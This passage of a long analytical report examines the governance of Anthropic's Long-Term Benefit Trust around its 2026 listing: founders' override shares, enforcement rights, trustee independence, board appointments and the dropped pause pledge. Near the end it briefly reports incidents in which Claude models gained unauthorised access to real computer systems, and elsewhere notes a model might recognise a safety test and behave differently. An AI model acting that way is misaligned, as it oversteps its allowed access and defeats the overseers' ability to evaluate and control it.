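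In the disputed release described earlier, the trustees replace two directors and win a four-to-three vote for delay. If four founders want to reverse this, they can direct the Class F share and ask the employees for support. The reversal fails if four founders refuse to support it or too few employees vote for it. Legal documents can't settle the outcome in advance, because it depends on what several thousand people think during a crisis.

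The trustees would do well to consider the employees before they act. A removal is much more likely to last if they can explain it publicly, with evidence that convinces technical staff. OpenAI's board gave very little explanation in 2023 and lost the support of its staff almost immediately.

The 2024 criticism therefore still applies after the listing, but in a different form. Investors who care mostly about profit can no longer take away the Trust's powers by themselves. But the seven people who direct the Class F share all own a great deal of Anthropic stock, and two of them are the chief executive and the president, whose work the Trust is supposed to oversee.

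Anthropic's defence, in its prospectus, is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have pledged to give away most of their stock, and somebody has to be able to act if the trustees make a terrible mistake. This defence is reasonable as long as the founders remain committed to the mission. But the Trust is most valuable if they lose that commitment, and then the same people could lead the effort to overrule it.

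The founders would at least struggle to use the override quietly, because they would have to ask many employees for their votes, and news of the request would almost certainly leak. Customers, regulators and politicians would then know that Anthropic's leaders were trying to overrule the body they had created to watch over the company. The prospect of that publicity might persuade some founders to accept a delay instead.

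### If the founders leave or the Class T share lapses

The founders' and employees' power to override the Trust depends on the Class F and Class E shares, which both end after most of the co-founders have left. thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on, though he describes it as a good governance body, not an AI safety body.

The trustees' position would therefore become much stronger once the founders were gone, at least on paper. But the board would also become staggered at that point, which could slow the trustees down. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) notes that large American companies have mostly abandoned staggered boards this century, because annual elections make directors more responsive to shareholders.

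Suppose two of the four Class T directors have terms that end in the first year, one in the second and one in the third. If the trustees could remove directors only for serious misconduct, they could replace two in the first year, too few to change the policy of a united board, and would have to wait until the second year to replace a third. The delay would protect Anthropic from a sudden change of direction by the trustees as well as from a hostile buyer, but it would make the Trust almost useless in an emergency lasting a few weeks. A clause letting the trustees remove Class T directors at any time would avoid the problem.

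Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T stock will end or pass to another holder. According to The Standard, the company's filing gives the aim as preserving "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the new holder had no commitment to the mission, directors would have to follow the charter's provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose.

This fallback is much weaker than the Trust. The balancing duty leaves directors wide discretion, and a new holder could choose people who care mainly about profit. Delaware also lets a company give up its status as a public benefit corporation if the board and a simple majority of the voting stock agree, unless its charter sets a higher threshold.

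If the Class T stock disappeared, the four directors it elects would normally be chosen in the general vote, unless the charter provides otherwise. While Class F exists, the co-founders would then elect all seven directors. After Class F ends, public shareholders would elect them, and Anthropic would look much like any other listed public benefit corporation. The founders therefore have the most to gain from an early end to the Trust, which is a good reason to require that people who do not work for them agree to it.

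### Who can enforce the trust agreement?

The trustees have a legal duty to use their powers for the Trust's purpose, and the company and certain groups of its stockholders can enforce that duty. Morley and colleagues explain that these stockholders must have owned enough of the company's equity for long enough, but do not specify how much or how long.

AI Lab Watch suspected that the power to enforce the Trust agreement gave Anthropic or its investors an easy way to undermine the Trust. That is probably too pessimistic. Enforcing an agreement normally means asking a court to make the trustees follow its terms, not to overrule their lawful decisions. A rule that stockholders must have held their shares for some time may also protect the trustees by preventing a hostile investor from buying a stake and suing immediately.

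The larger problem is that most of the people with a right to enforce the agreement are the people the Trust is supposed to restrain. Long-standing stockholders have a reason to sue if the trustees hurt the share price by being too cautious, but little reason to sue if the trustees approve every profitable plan and ignore the public. Anthropic could sue on the public's behalf, but its board would normally decide whether to, and the trustees elect a majority of the board.

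According to the Trust's drafters, customers, AI researchers and people harmed by a model have no right to enforce the agreement. No public official is responsible for supervising the trustees either. A state attorney general can sue the trustees of a charity for misusing its property, and California's attorney general used such authority to obtain commitments from OpenAI, whose parent is a charity. But Anthropic's Trust is not a charity. Its purpose includes the company's pursuit of profit, and its drafters relied on a Delaware statute for non-charitable trusts.

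Delaware also lets a trust document excuse trustees from personal liability for almost anything short of wilful misconduct. If Anthropic's agreement includes such a clause, a successful plaintiff might get a court order against careless trustees but no money from them. Some protection is sensible, because few qualified people would accept the job if a mistake about a trillion-dollar company could bankrupt them.

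The trustees are accountable mainly to each other. Each serves a one-year term, which Morley and colleagues say ensures frequent evaluation by the other trustees. The trustees could use these evaluations to remove a colleague who never attends meetings or has developed a conflict of interest. The evaluations are less useful if all the trustees make the same mistake, or if they like each other too much to refuse a colleague another term.

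A separate agreement lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse for reasons such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding work whose burden would far outweigh its value. This access goes well beyond the records that Delaware lets an ordinary shareholder inspect, and makes it harder for trustees to excuse inaction by claiming that managers told them nothing. Anthropic could still delay a request for weeks by arguing about the exceptions.

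loops thought that Anthropic might publish the trust agreement as part of the offering, since companies that sell shares to the public usually have to file their important contracts. Anthropic's registration statement came with 33 exhibits, according to Rijo. If the trust agreement is among them, lawyers can now check the enforcement rules and much of the old complaint about secrecy no longer applies.

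Listing generally requires Anthropic to tell investors within four business days if it amends its charter. This partly meets AI Lab Watch's request that the company promise to announce changes to the Trust. The requirement less clearly covers amendments to the trust agreement, because that document belongs to the Trust, not the company.

### Does the Trust have a controlling stockholder's duties?

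Delaware law restricts what a controlling stockholder can do to a company and its other owners. A March 2025 amendment to section 144 of the state's corporate code defines the term. It covers anyone who holds a majority of the votes in general board elections, or a majority of the votes for a group of directors who can outvote the others. It also covers anyone with the right to choose a majority of the directors at their own discretion, and anyone with at least a third of the votes and enough power over management to have as much control as a majority stockholder.

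The Trust appears to meet the definition, since it holds all the votes for four of the seven directors. But one of those four seats needs an additional approval, so a lawyer for the Trust could argue that the trustees freely choose only three directors, which is not a majority. An opponent could answer that the Trust still casts the only vote for the fourth.

Founder LLC is probably a controlling stockholder as well, because it has 50.1% of the votes in the general election. Anthropic may therefore have two, each with power over something that the other cannot decide alone.

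Most lawsuits against controlling stockholders concern money. For example, a majority owner might buy out the others at an unfairly low price or make the company sign an expensive contract with another business the owner controls. The 2025 amendments make such deals easier to defend if independent directors or the other stockholders approve them. These rules matter little for the Trust, which can't receive profit from Anthropic, but they could matter for the founders.

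A 2024 case about Sears Hometown, an American retailer, involved actions closer to those the trustees might take. Its controlling stockholder, Edward Lampert, removed two directors and changed the company's bylaws to stop a plan to liquidate part of the business. Delaware's Court of Chancery held that a controller who uses their votes to change the company's course must not harm it or its other stockholders intentionally or through gross negligence. The judge also examined whether Lampert had acted in good faith, for a legitimate purpose and by reasonable means, and found that he had, but ruled against him over the terms of a later buyout.

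Shareholders could ask a court to apply reasoning similar to that in the Sears Hometown case if the trustees removed two directors to delay a model's release. The trustees would have a good defense if they had studied the evidence and honestly believed the release was dangerous. The law is less certain here than for an ordinary company, because Anthropic's directors must consider people outside the company and Sears Hometown did not involve a public benefit corporation.

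Under the 2025 amendments, controlling stockholders no longer owe damages for carelessness. They can still be liable for disloyalty, bad faith or taking an improper personal benefit, though trustees with no stake in Anthropic would rarely have such a benefit to take. A judge could still suspend the removal of a director while the case continued, and even a two-week delay might let the disputed release go ahead.

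These duties do little about trustees who are too passive. Delaware courts have generally allowed controlling stockholders not to vote. A trustee who fears a lawsuit could therefore decide it is safer to leave a bad director in place than to remove them, although the trust agreement might require action. Nobody outside the company and its qualifying stockholders could force the trustees to follow the agreement.

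### Who can sue over the balancing duty?

Stockholders can also sue to enforce the directors' own balancing duty under section 367 of Delaware's corporate code. Since Anthropic listed, plaintiffs have needed to hold only $2 million of its stock between them. Before that, they needed 2% of the stock, which would be worth $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

The lower threshold makes it easier to sue, both for investors who believe Anthropic released a model too early and for those who believe it wasted money by delaying one. Holders of non-voting Class N stock also qualify, because the threshold is based on shares rather than votes.

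If the directors neglect the mission, the trustees can replace the four they elect, but the Trust cannot sue any of the seven under section 367 unless other stockholders with enough shares join it. The Trust does not meet the ownership threshold on its own because its single share is far less than 2% of the company's stock and has no economic rights that would make it worth $2 million.

Of the possible plaintiffs, charities may be the most likely to care about the public. The founders and employees have pledged them a great deal of stock, far more than $2 million. But a charity may hesitate to sue a company whose leaders are its largest donors, especially if it hopes for more donations.

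Anyone who sues will find the case hard to win. The directors need only be informed and free of conflicts, and make a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. Releasing a model now would usually meet this standard, and so would testing it for three more months. Owning Anthropic stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest under this rule, unless the charter provides otherwise.

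Even a successful plaintiff would probably not recover damages. Under Delaware law, directors' failure to balance the required interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the company's charter treats it that way, and charters usually protect directors from paying damages for lesser mistakes. The plaintiff could instead ask for a court order, such as one requiring the board to reconsider a decision with proper information.

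Plaintiffs may also struggle to find evidence. The 2025 amendments narrowed the records that stockholders can demand from a Delaware company, mostly to formal documents such as board minutes and the materials that directors received. Stockholders might not be able to get an engineer's warning that never reached the board.

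## How independent are the trustees?

Courts and stockholders can do little about trustees who go along with the company, so a lot depends on who the trustees are and how close they are to Anthropic. A trustee could own part of the company, depend on it for pay or a future job, or work for an organisation that its founders and staff may fund. Anthropic plainly forbids trustees to own its stock but has said much less publicly about the other ties.

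### What the no-stake rule covers

In 2023 Anthropic called the trustees "financially disinterested" and said it had designed the Trust to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. When it announced Bernanke's appointment in July 2026, it said trustees hold no equity, take no share of the profits and are paid only for their time and service. Anthropic wrote more cautiously in its registration statement that the Trust "is intended to operate" as a body of financially disinterested trustees. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which reposts a news report, the filing's stated aim is to minimise the trustees' exposure to the company's financial performance. The trustees also can't sell the Class T share.

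Under any of these wordings, a sitting trustee can't own Anthropic shares or options. But Anthropic has not publicly defined "financially disinterested" in detail. A definition would normally appear in the trust agreement, which the company had not published by October 2026. That month, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, described the Trust as opaque. That is fair on this point, because outsiders can't tell whether the rule covers a trustee's family, investment funds or shares a trustee buys after leaving.

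American conflict-of-interest law offers an example of a detailed rule. Federal officials must stay out of a matter if it could affect their own finances or those of a spouse, a young child, an outside employer, or anyone with whom they are discussing a future job. Regulations make exceptions for small holdings and diversified funds. Anthropic's public statements cover only what the trustees themselves hold.

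The simplest question is whether a trustee's family can hold Anthropic stock. Suppose a trustee's husband worked at Anthropic and held $5 million of its stock. The trustee would own no equity, but a 20% fall in the price would cost the household $1 million. A sensible trust agreement would forbid this, and Anthropic's may well do so.

Indirect ownership through funds became a more practical problem when Anthropic listed in November 2026. Before then, hardly anyone could own its stock by accident, but a company worth $1.5 trillion will soon be in many pension and index funds. If Anthropic made up 2% of a fund, a trustee with $1 million in it would indirectly own $20,000 of the company's stock. That is too little to worry about, and a rule against it would exclude almost anyone with a pension from serving as a trustee.

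Amazon's stake in Anthropic is worth about $220 billion at the listing valuation, and Google's, which Zinner puts at 13.4%, is worth about $200 billion. A trustee with most of their savings in Amazon would therefore have some interest in Anthropic's success without owning any of its shares. There is no evidence that any trustee is in this position. But while securities rules require Anthropic to publish the shareholdings of its directors and top executives, they don't clearly require it to publish those of trustees, let alone trustees' other investments.

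### Pay and future jobs

Anthropic has not said how much the trustees earn or who pays them. Their pay probably comes from the company, because the Trust's only known property is a share that pays nothing. A fixed fee gives trustees no reason to want a higher share price, though it could make them reluctant to upset whoever sets it.

How much the fee affects the trustees' independence depends on its size. All four trustees at the time of the listing had established careers elsewhere, so a modest payment would be unlikely to influence them, but several hundred thousand dollars a year might. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the amount and naming the person or committee that decides it.

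A future job at the company is a stronger tie, and one trustee has taken such a job. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026, when he was planning to return to Stanford University later that year. In August he left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its policy work and its relations with governments. Anthropic said the trustees would choose his successor in the normal way.

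Cuéllar did not hold both positions at once, and there is no sign that he favoured the company as a trustee. But he was still a trustee when the Trust appointed Bernanke in July, and he left only weeks later. Anthropic did not say when it began discussing the job with him or whether he had withdrawn from the Trust's work during those discussions. US federal law requires federal officials to stay out of matters affecting a prospective employer. Anthropic has not announced any waiting period for former trustees.

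The no-stake rule does little about this problem. Technology companies usually pay senior executives largely in stock, so a trustee who moves to Anthropic may soon own a stake they could not have held under the rule a few weeks earlier. The other trustees now know this is possible, and one who hoped for a similar offer would have a reason to stay on good terms with the chief executive. A ban on working for Anthropic for two years after leaving the Trust would remove most of that temptation.

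Trustees can also become involved in the work they oversee. For example, Anthropic said that Bernanke would contribute to its economic research. His advice is useful to the company, and the trustees have always had an advisory role, but he would find it harder to criticise research he had helped to shape.

### How the Trust chooses its members

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, so the people the Trust was meant to hold to account had a large part in selecting its members. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five individuals was "a gamble of sorts" on their character. He thought the founders' involvement might help preserve the company's mission but also raised questions about the trustees' independence.

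Anthropic's founders knew what they wanted the Trust to protect and had good reason to look for trustees who shared their concern about AI. They were also unlikely to choose anyone who thought Anthropic should not build advanced models.

Zinner reports that sitting trustees now elect new ones by majority vote. They must notify the board's nominating committee in advance, though Anthropic has described the process as consultation with the company when announcing new trustees. Consultation would let the company give its opinion of a candidate, while notice would only inform it of the choice, but neither would give it a veto.

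Company leaders meet candidates. Richard Fontaine, who joined the Trust in 2025, said in the statement published by Anthropic that conversations with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, had helped convince him the company took AI's risks seriously. Any careful candidate would want such a meeting, but it also lets the Amodeis form a view of the candidate, and trustees who value good relations with them might hesitate to appoint someone the Amodeis dislike.

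The nominating committee may have more control over one of the directors. One Class T seat requires an additional approval to appoint or remove its director, and HeadTopics reports that this approval comes from the committee. It adds that the founders are expected to control the committee, though Daniela Amodei is the only founder The Standard lists as a member. If this is right, the Trust needs a company committee's agreement to appoint or remove the director who gives it a majority.

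Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. Short terms often weaken an overseer. Governors of the US Federal Reserve, for instance, serve for up to 14 years so that they needn't please the politicians who might reappoint them. The danger is smaller at the Trust because the other trustees decide on renewals and can keep a trustee who annoys Anthropic's managers.

The same arrangement could make it hard for a trustee to disagree with colleagues. Someone who repeatedly criticises the other trustees could lose their seat within a year without anyone having to give a reason. A single longer term, perhaps of five years, would better protect critics and stop anyone from serving indefinitely. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, has served since 2023 and is the only one of the original five who remains.

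Vacancies make each trustee's vote more important. The Trust has not had five members since December 2023, and for more than a year from April 2024 it had only three, so two people could have formed a majority. It had three again in the autumn of 2026, when it appointed Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist.

### From AI safety to national security and economics

Nine people have served on the Trust. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, named the four who were in office a month before the listing:

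| Trustee | Main position when appointed | Time on the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity | Since 2023 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank | Since June 2025 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist at the Brookings Institution | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Professor of physics and astronomy at Harvard | Since October 2026 |
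| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research institute | 2023 to December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January to August 2026 |

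Matheny left to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano went to the US government's AI Safety Institute. When Cuéllar joined, Anthropic said only that Bahl and Robinson had concluded their terms. Both praised the company's leaders as they left, but this reveals little because people rarely criticise an organisation in a farewell statement on its own website.

The original trustees came mainly from AI safety and philanthropy. Christiano was one of the best-known researchers on making AI systems do what people intend. Robinson worked in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good and has been an important source of money and staff for AI safety. Shah and Bahl ran health charities. Matheny had worked in national security, so the trustees included someone with that experience from the start.

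The people appointed since then have had different careers. Fontaine worked at the National Security Council and the State Department. Cuéllar served under three presidents and helped lead California's working group on advanced AI models. Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis and later won a Nobel prize. Stubbs worked on the discovery that the universe's expansion is speeding up, and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence.

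Anthropic presents this as a response to the growing effects of AI on security, health, jobs and public institutions. Shah argued similarly in January 2026 that the Trust needed people who understood competition between countries. There is a good case for this view, because the trustees' main task is to choose directors, and people who have led large institutions may judge candidates better than a technical researcher would. They may also find it easier to stand up to a famous chief executive.

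The change could also make the Trust more independent of Anthropic's founders. They come from the AI safety community, where many people have worked together, received money from the same donors or known each other for years. A former central banker or an astrophysicist is less likely to depend on the founders' friends for their reputation or next job.

A less favourable reading is that the trustees have become more eminent but less able to check what the company tells them. None of the four trustees at the time of the listing had made a career in AI safety. If managers reported that a model had passed a test for dangerous behaviour, Christiano could have asked whether the model might have recognised the test and behaved differently. The current trustees would be more likely to need someone else to suggest that question.

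In its registration statement, Anthropic listed expertise in AI safety first among the qualifications it intends the trustees to have. Three months earlier, when Bernanke joined, its description of the trustees' combined experience covered global health, national security, law, policy and economics, but did not mention AI safety.

The new appointments also suit Anthropic's interests. The company sells to governments and wants influence over AI policy, so it benefits from having trustees with connections in Washington. When Dario Amodei welcomed Fontaine, he said he had long believed that democracies must keep the lead in AI. A trustee who agrees with the chief executive on such an important question may be an excellent choice, but is less likely to challenge him on it.

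The lack of a safety researcher seems a weakness, though it isn't evidence that the company has captured the Trust. The trustees can ask Anthropic for resources, which they could use to hire their own technical advisers. They could also give the vacant fifth seat to a safety researcher. Suitable people do take such roles. For example, in September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and became a non-voting observer on its company board.

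### Money for trustees' employers and causes

A trustee with no shares could still benefit if Anthropic's wealth reached an organisation or cause they cared about. At the time of the listing, all four trustees had positions at non-profit institutions, which rely partly on donations. Shah and Fontaine run theirs and have to worry about raising money.

The co-founders' charitable pledges would come to about $110 billion at the offer price. Kahn reports that Anthropic is also putting 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation, into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund, which is separate from the Trust, will give to philanthropic organisations and may help people whom AI has harmed, such as workers who have lost their jobs.

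Kahn, Zinner and Financial Express do not mention any gift from the founders, their foundations or the new fund to a current trustee's employer. The tie is therefore only a possibility, and it is not grounds for accusing the trustees of a conflict. But it will become harder to avoid as the pledged money is spent, because almost any large charity in global health or AI policy could be a candidate for a share of it.

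The value of these gifts will depend on Anthropic's share price. If the price halved, the fund's shares would lose about $37 billion, and its grants would probably have to shrink. A trustee who ran a health charity might worry about this even if the charity had never received money from Anthropic. It would help to require trustees to disclose gifts their employers receive from Anthropic's founders or the fund, and to stay out of decisions affected by those gifts. A complete ban on such gifts would probably go too far, since a charity's patients could lose help because its chief executive is a trustee.

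Matheny's resignation suggests that the Trust, or at least Matheny, once took ties through an employer seriously. Fontaine also runs an institute that works on AI policy, and he has kept both positions. The two cases may differ in ways Anthropic hasn't made public, but without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the trustees apply the same test to everyone.

### The directors they elect can own stock

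The no-stake rule applies to trustees but not to the Class T directors, who vote on the company's decisions. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is a Class T director along with Vas Narasimhan and, by inference, Chris Liddell. All three have a financial interest in Anthropic, according to Financial Express, which took the figures from the prospectus:

| Class T director | Anthropic shares | Value at $83 a share | Further purchase under consideration |
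|---|---|---|---|
| Reed Hastings | 9,410 | About $0.8 million | Up to $300 million, by a charitable fund he established |
| Chris Liddell | 9,410 | About $0.8 million | Up to $3 million, with his wife through a trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | 176,050 | About $14.6 million | None |

Hastings and Liddell hold their shares as restricted stock units, which are a company's promises to deliver stock later, usually if the person stays for a set time. Narasimhan has 6,280 of these and holds his other 169,770 shares through a company he controls. It is unclear whether he acquired those before or after the Trust chose him.

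Hastings's fund and the Liddells expressed interest in buying shares but did not commit to buying any. Any shares the Liddells bought would count as Liddell's own under securities rules. Hastings's fund is a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity whose founder has permanently given up the money but can recommend how to use it. He would make no personal profit from its shares. If he cares about the causes the fund supports, he would still have some reason to care about the share price, and the fund's possible $300 million purchase is more than 380 times the value of his own shares.

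When Anthropic's shares fell to $88.91 on their second day of trading, Narasimhan's holding lost about $1.5 million. The trustees who elected him lost nothing, but he would have a vote on whether to delay a model and risk a much larger fall, and they would not.

Anthropic hoped that the Trust would balance directors' usual ties to stockholders, such as payment in shares, but the company now gives Class T directors stock as well. The trustees still have no money of their own at stake when they choose these directors, and they can replace one who seems too concerned with the share price. But the directors make the decisions, and their stock puts them under the financial pressure that the rule keeps away from the trustees.

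The effect will vary between directors. Hastings is a billionaire, and $800,000 is unlikely to change his opinion on a safety test. Most large companies pay directors partly in stock, and the Trust might struggle to attract experienced people without it. Some investors would also trust a director more if they had money at risk. Narasimhan's and Liddell's interests deserve closer attention because they sit on the board's safety and risk committee.

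Liddell's possible purchase also shows why it matters whether trustees' families can buy shares. A director can buy shares with his wife through a trust, and the company has to report it in the prospectus. Anthropic has not said whether a trustee's family could do the same, or whether the public would find out.

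## What has the Trust done since 2023?

Most of the Trust's publicly known decisions have been about who serves as a trustee or director. The trustees have elected four new trustees and, counting Chris Liddell, four directors. They advise Anthropic in private, so these elections are the best public evidence of how they use their power. The Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024, but the directors it elected did not make up a majority until April 2026, and they lost that majority five weeks later.

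### Four directors in two years

The Trust elected its first director, Jay Kreps, in May 2024, a year after Anthropic created the Class T stock. Kreps was co-founder and chief executive of Confluent, a data software company. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* gives largely commercial reasons for welcoming him: he had built successful technology companies, and he understood the data systems that Anthropic's business customers use. Anthropic announced at the same time that Luke Muehlhauser was leaving the board to concentrate on his AI policy work at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research.

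AI Lab Watch had published its essay on whether the Trust was powerless only days earlier, and some readers suspected that Anthropic had rushed the announcement in response. The criticism may have affected the timing, but it is very unlikely to have caused the appointment, because finding a director usually takes months.

The trustees elected Reed Hastings to Anthropic's board a year later. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, said they chose him for his leadership, his philanthropy and his commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Hastings had served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft, and had recently given Bowdoin College $50 million to study how AI will change work, relationships and education.

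Liddell joined the board on 13 February 2026, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026). He had been finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors and had helped take GM public, useful experience for a company that would list nine months later. Vas Narasimhan joined on 14 April. He had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines at Novartis, so he has probably had the most practice of the four at deciding when a risky product is ready for release.

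None of the four made a career in AI safety. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, pointed to the same gap among the trustees in an online discussion before the listing, but noted that Ben Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. But a trustee can take that danger seriously without being able to judge a safety test, and the directors who vote on releases also need some of that ability.

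### Who was the fourth?

When Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic said that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority. That requires at least four of the seven directors, but the company had publicly credited the Trust with appointing only Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan. R&D World's *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had not named the fourth.

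Kingston first assumed it was Liddell, then decided that Anthropic was more likely counting its president, Daniela Amodei. Later, loops listed Liddell as the Trust's choice and both Amodeis as directors elected by common stockholders. That is the more natural reading, but it relies on elimination and would be wrong if Daniela Amodei held one of the Trust's seats.

The size of the board may explain the confusion. After Hastings joined in May 2025, Dario and Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Kreps and Hastings held all five seats. The Trust had the right to fill three of them and had publicly filled two, so one of the other three directors held a seat the Trust could have given to someone else. If that director was Daniela Amodei, she may have counted as a Trust director until the board grew to seven seats and made room for her in a seat the Trust doesn't fill.

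The answer matters because the Trust is supposed to check management. If Anthropic's April count included its president, the Trust had elected only three directors from outside the company, one short of a majority. If the fourth director was Liddell, outsiders elected by the Trust briefly held a majority.

### Seventeen months to a majority, then a vacancy

The table treats Liddell as the Trust's choice:

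| Date | Event | Seats the Trust could fill | Seats it had filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Kreps joins | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| November 2024 | Right to a majority begins | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| May 2025 | Hastings joins | 3 of 5 | 2 |
| February 2026 | Liddell joins | 4 of 7 | 3 |
| April 2026 | Narasimhan joins | 4 of 7 | 4 |
| May 2026 | Kreps leaves | 4 of 7 | 3 |

The trustees took about 17 months to elect a majority of the board after gaining the right to do so. Anthropic did not explain the delay when it announced Narasimhan's election. The majority was still in place more than a year before the four-year limit the company had promised in 2023.

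The Trust also had only three trustees until June 2025, all of whom ran other organisations. The five-member board was full, so filling the third seat would have meant replacing one of the Amodeis or Razavi, who represented investors. Enlarging the board avoided that confrontation.

These explanations cover only part of the delay. Until Hastings joined, the board had four members and an empty fifth seat, which the Trust had been entitled to fill since July 2024. The trustees may have been searching carefully, or they may not have thought the appointment urgent. They had little reason to hurry if they trusted the founders, but overseers who don't use their powers until they distrust the people they oversee may act too late.

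Kreps stepped down on 22 May 2026, 38 days after Narasimhan's election, and loops presumed that he had a conflict of interest. His departure left the board with three Trust directors and three others. The seat was still empty on 7 October, six weeks before the listing. A Reuters report that KSL published later that month identified Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan by their board roles but mentioned no successor to Kreps.

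This vacancy is harder to excuse than the earlier delay. The trustees knew that it had ended their majority and that Anthropic was preparing to go public, and they had a few months to find one person. They may have chosen someone who could not start immediately, or the empty seat may have been the one that needs an additional approval, but nobody has publicly given either explanation. Even in August, when Anthropic was describing its response to the intrusions by its models, the Trust could not have won a contested board vote.

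### The Trust's part in the safety policy

The trustees have another formal role under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules that call for stronger precautions as models become more capable. Since the first version in September 2023, the board has had to consult the Trust before approving changes. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose those changes.

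Under that version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also had to notify the board and the Trust before going ahead with a model that needed stronger safeguards. They had to send their decision along with the reports and feedback behind it, so the trustees would not have to rely entirely on a worried director to tell them about a disputed release. But the policy set no minimum period between sending the documents and releasing the model, and the trustees could not veto the decision.

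Employees could anonymously report possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board of substantial cases. If a report concerned the officer, it could go to one or more directors instead. Reports did not have to go to the Trust. Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, is a co-founder, so an employee who suspected the founders of breaking the policy would ordinarily have reported it to one of them.

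The trustees may have gained more power since then. According to *The Filing*, an unsigned blog post by thesythesis.ai, they have the right to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which describe the dangers of its models. The blog is a weak source. This right would be valuable because trustees without technical training could get an independent opinion. Outside reviews do happen. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recently questioned the methods in one of these reports but agreed that the risk was low, as thezvi noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

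### The pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. That commitment had been the company's clearest promise to put safety ahead of its market position, and Anthropic had created the Trust to deal with conflicts between the two.

The rules then in force required the board to consult the trustees, who were Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Cuéllar had joined a month earlier. If Anthropic followed its procedure, all three had a chance to comment before the change took effect on 24 February, but it is not clear what they advised or whether their advice changed the draft.

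The Trust's directors probably could not have stopped the change. Liddell had joined 11 days earlier, giving the board three Trust directors and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie. If the trustees had filled all their seats by then, their four directors could have blocked the change by voting together. The fourth, Narasimhan, joined seven weeks after the change.

From 14 April to 22 May, the Trust's directors had enough votes to reopen the question. The commitment had not been restored when Anthropic listed in November, and there is no sign that they tried to restore it. They may have honestly agreed with dropping it. If competitors keep going, a company that pauses alone might lose its influence without making anyone safer. Anthropic still seems to hold a version of this view, as thezvi concluded from its registration statement that it would not slow down unless the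 whole industry did. The trustees could accept that argument without neglecting their duty to balance profit and public benefit.

The trustees have not said publicly whether they accepted Anthropic's withdrawal of a major safety promise. The people who bought Anthropic's shares in November, and the public whose interests the Trust is supposed to protect, could learn of the withdrawal but not what the company's independent overseers thought of it.

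### The other tests of 2026

At about the same time, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, was defending limits on his product at considerable cost, so trustees who cared about the mission may have seen no reason to intervene. The dispute also showed a limit of the Trust's design, because electing most of the board protects a company from investors who want more profit but does much less against a government that can cut off its business.

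On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These incidents tested the company's own conduct more directly. Anthropic later changed its security practices and planned an independent review with METR. It wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence that the models had bad goals, and then walked the claim back, according to the critic Nathan Calvin.

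The trustees had good reason to ask whether managers had described the incidents accurately. They may have pressed for the METR review, but Anthropic presented the plan as its own. After Cuéllar moved to the company in August, only three trustees remained to follow up.

The clearest evidence from 2026 concerns the founders' new voting share, which required a charter change that the board had to approve. If Kreps's seat was still empty when the board voted, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan could probably have blocked the change by voting together. They could have forced a tie, which the chief executive probably could not have broken because he had an obvious conflict of interest over a share he would help to direct. Anthropic created the share, so presumably at least one of the three supported it or chose not to oppose it.

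American securities law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign its registration statement. The Amodeis and Razavi are only three of Anthropic's seven directors, so at least one director elected by the Trust must have signed the listing document that described the founders' share.

A director's signature does not prove that the trustees approved, because directors use their own judgement. But the trustees probably knew about a plan this large, and they could have objected. A trustee might reasonably have supported the plan even though it gave the founders more power over the Trust, because a founders' majority protects the company from public shareholders who care only about profit.

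### How much does silence show?

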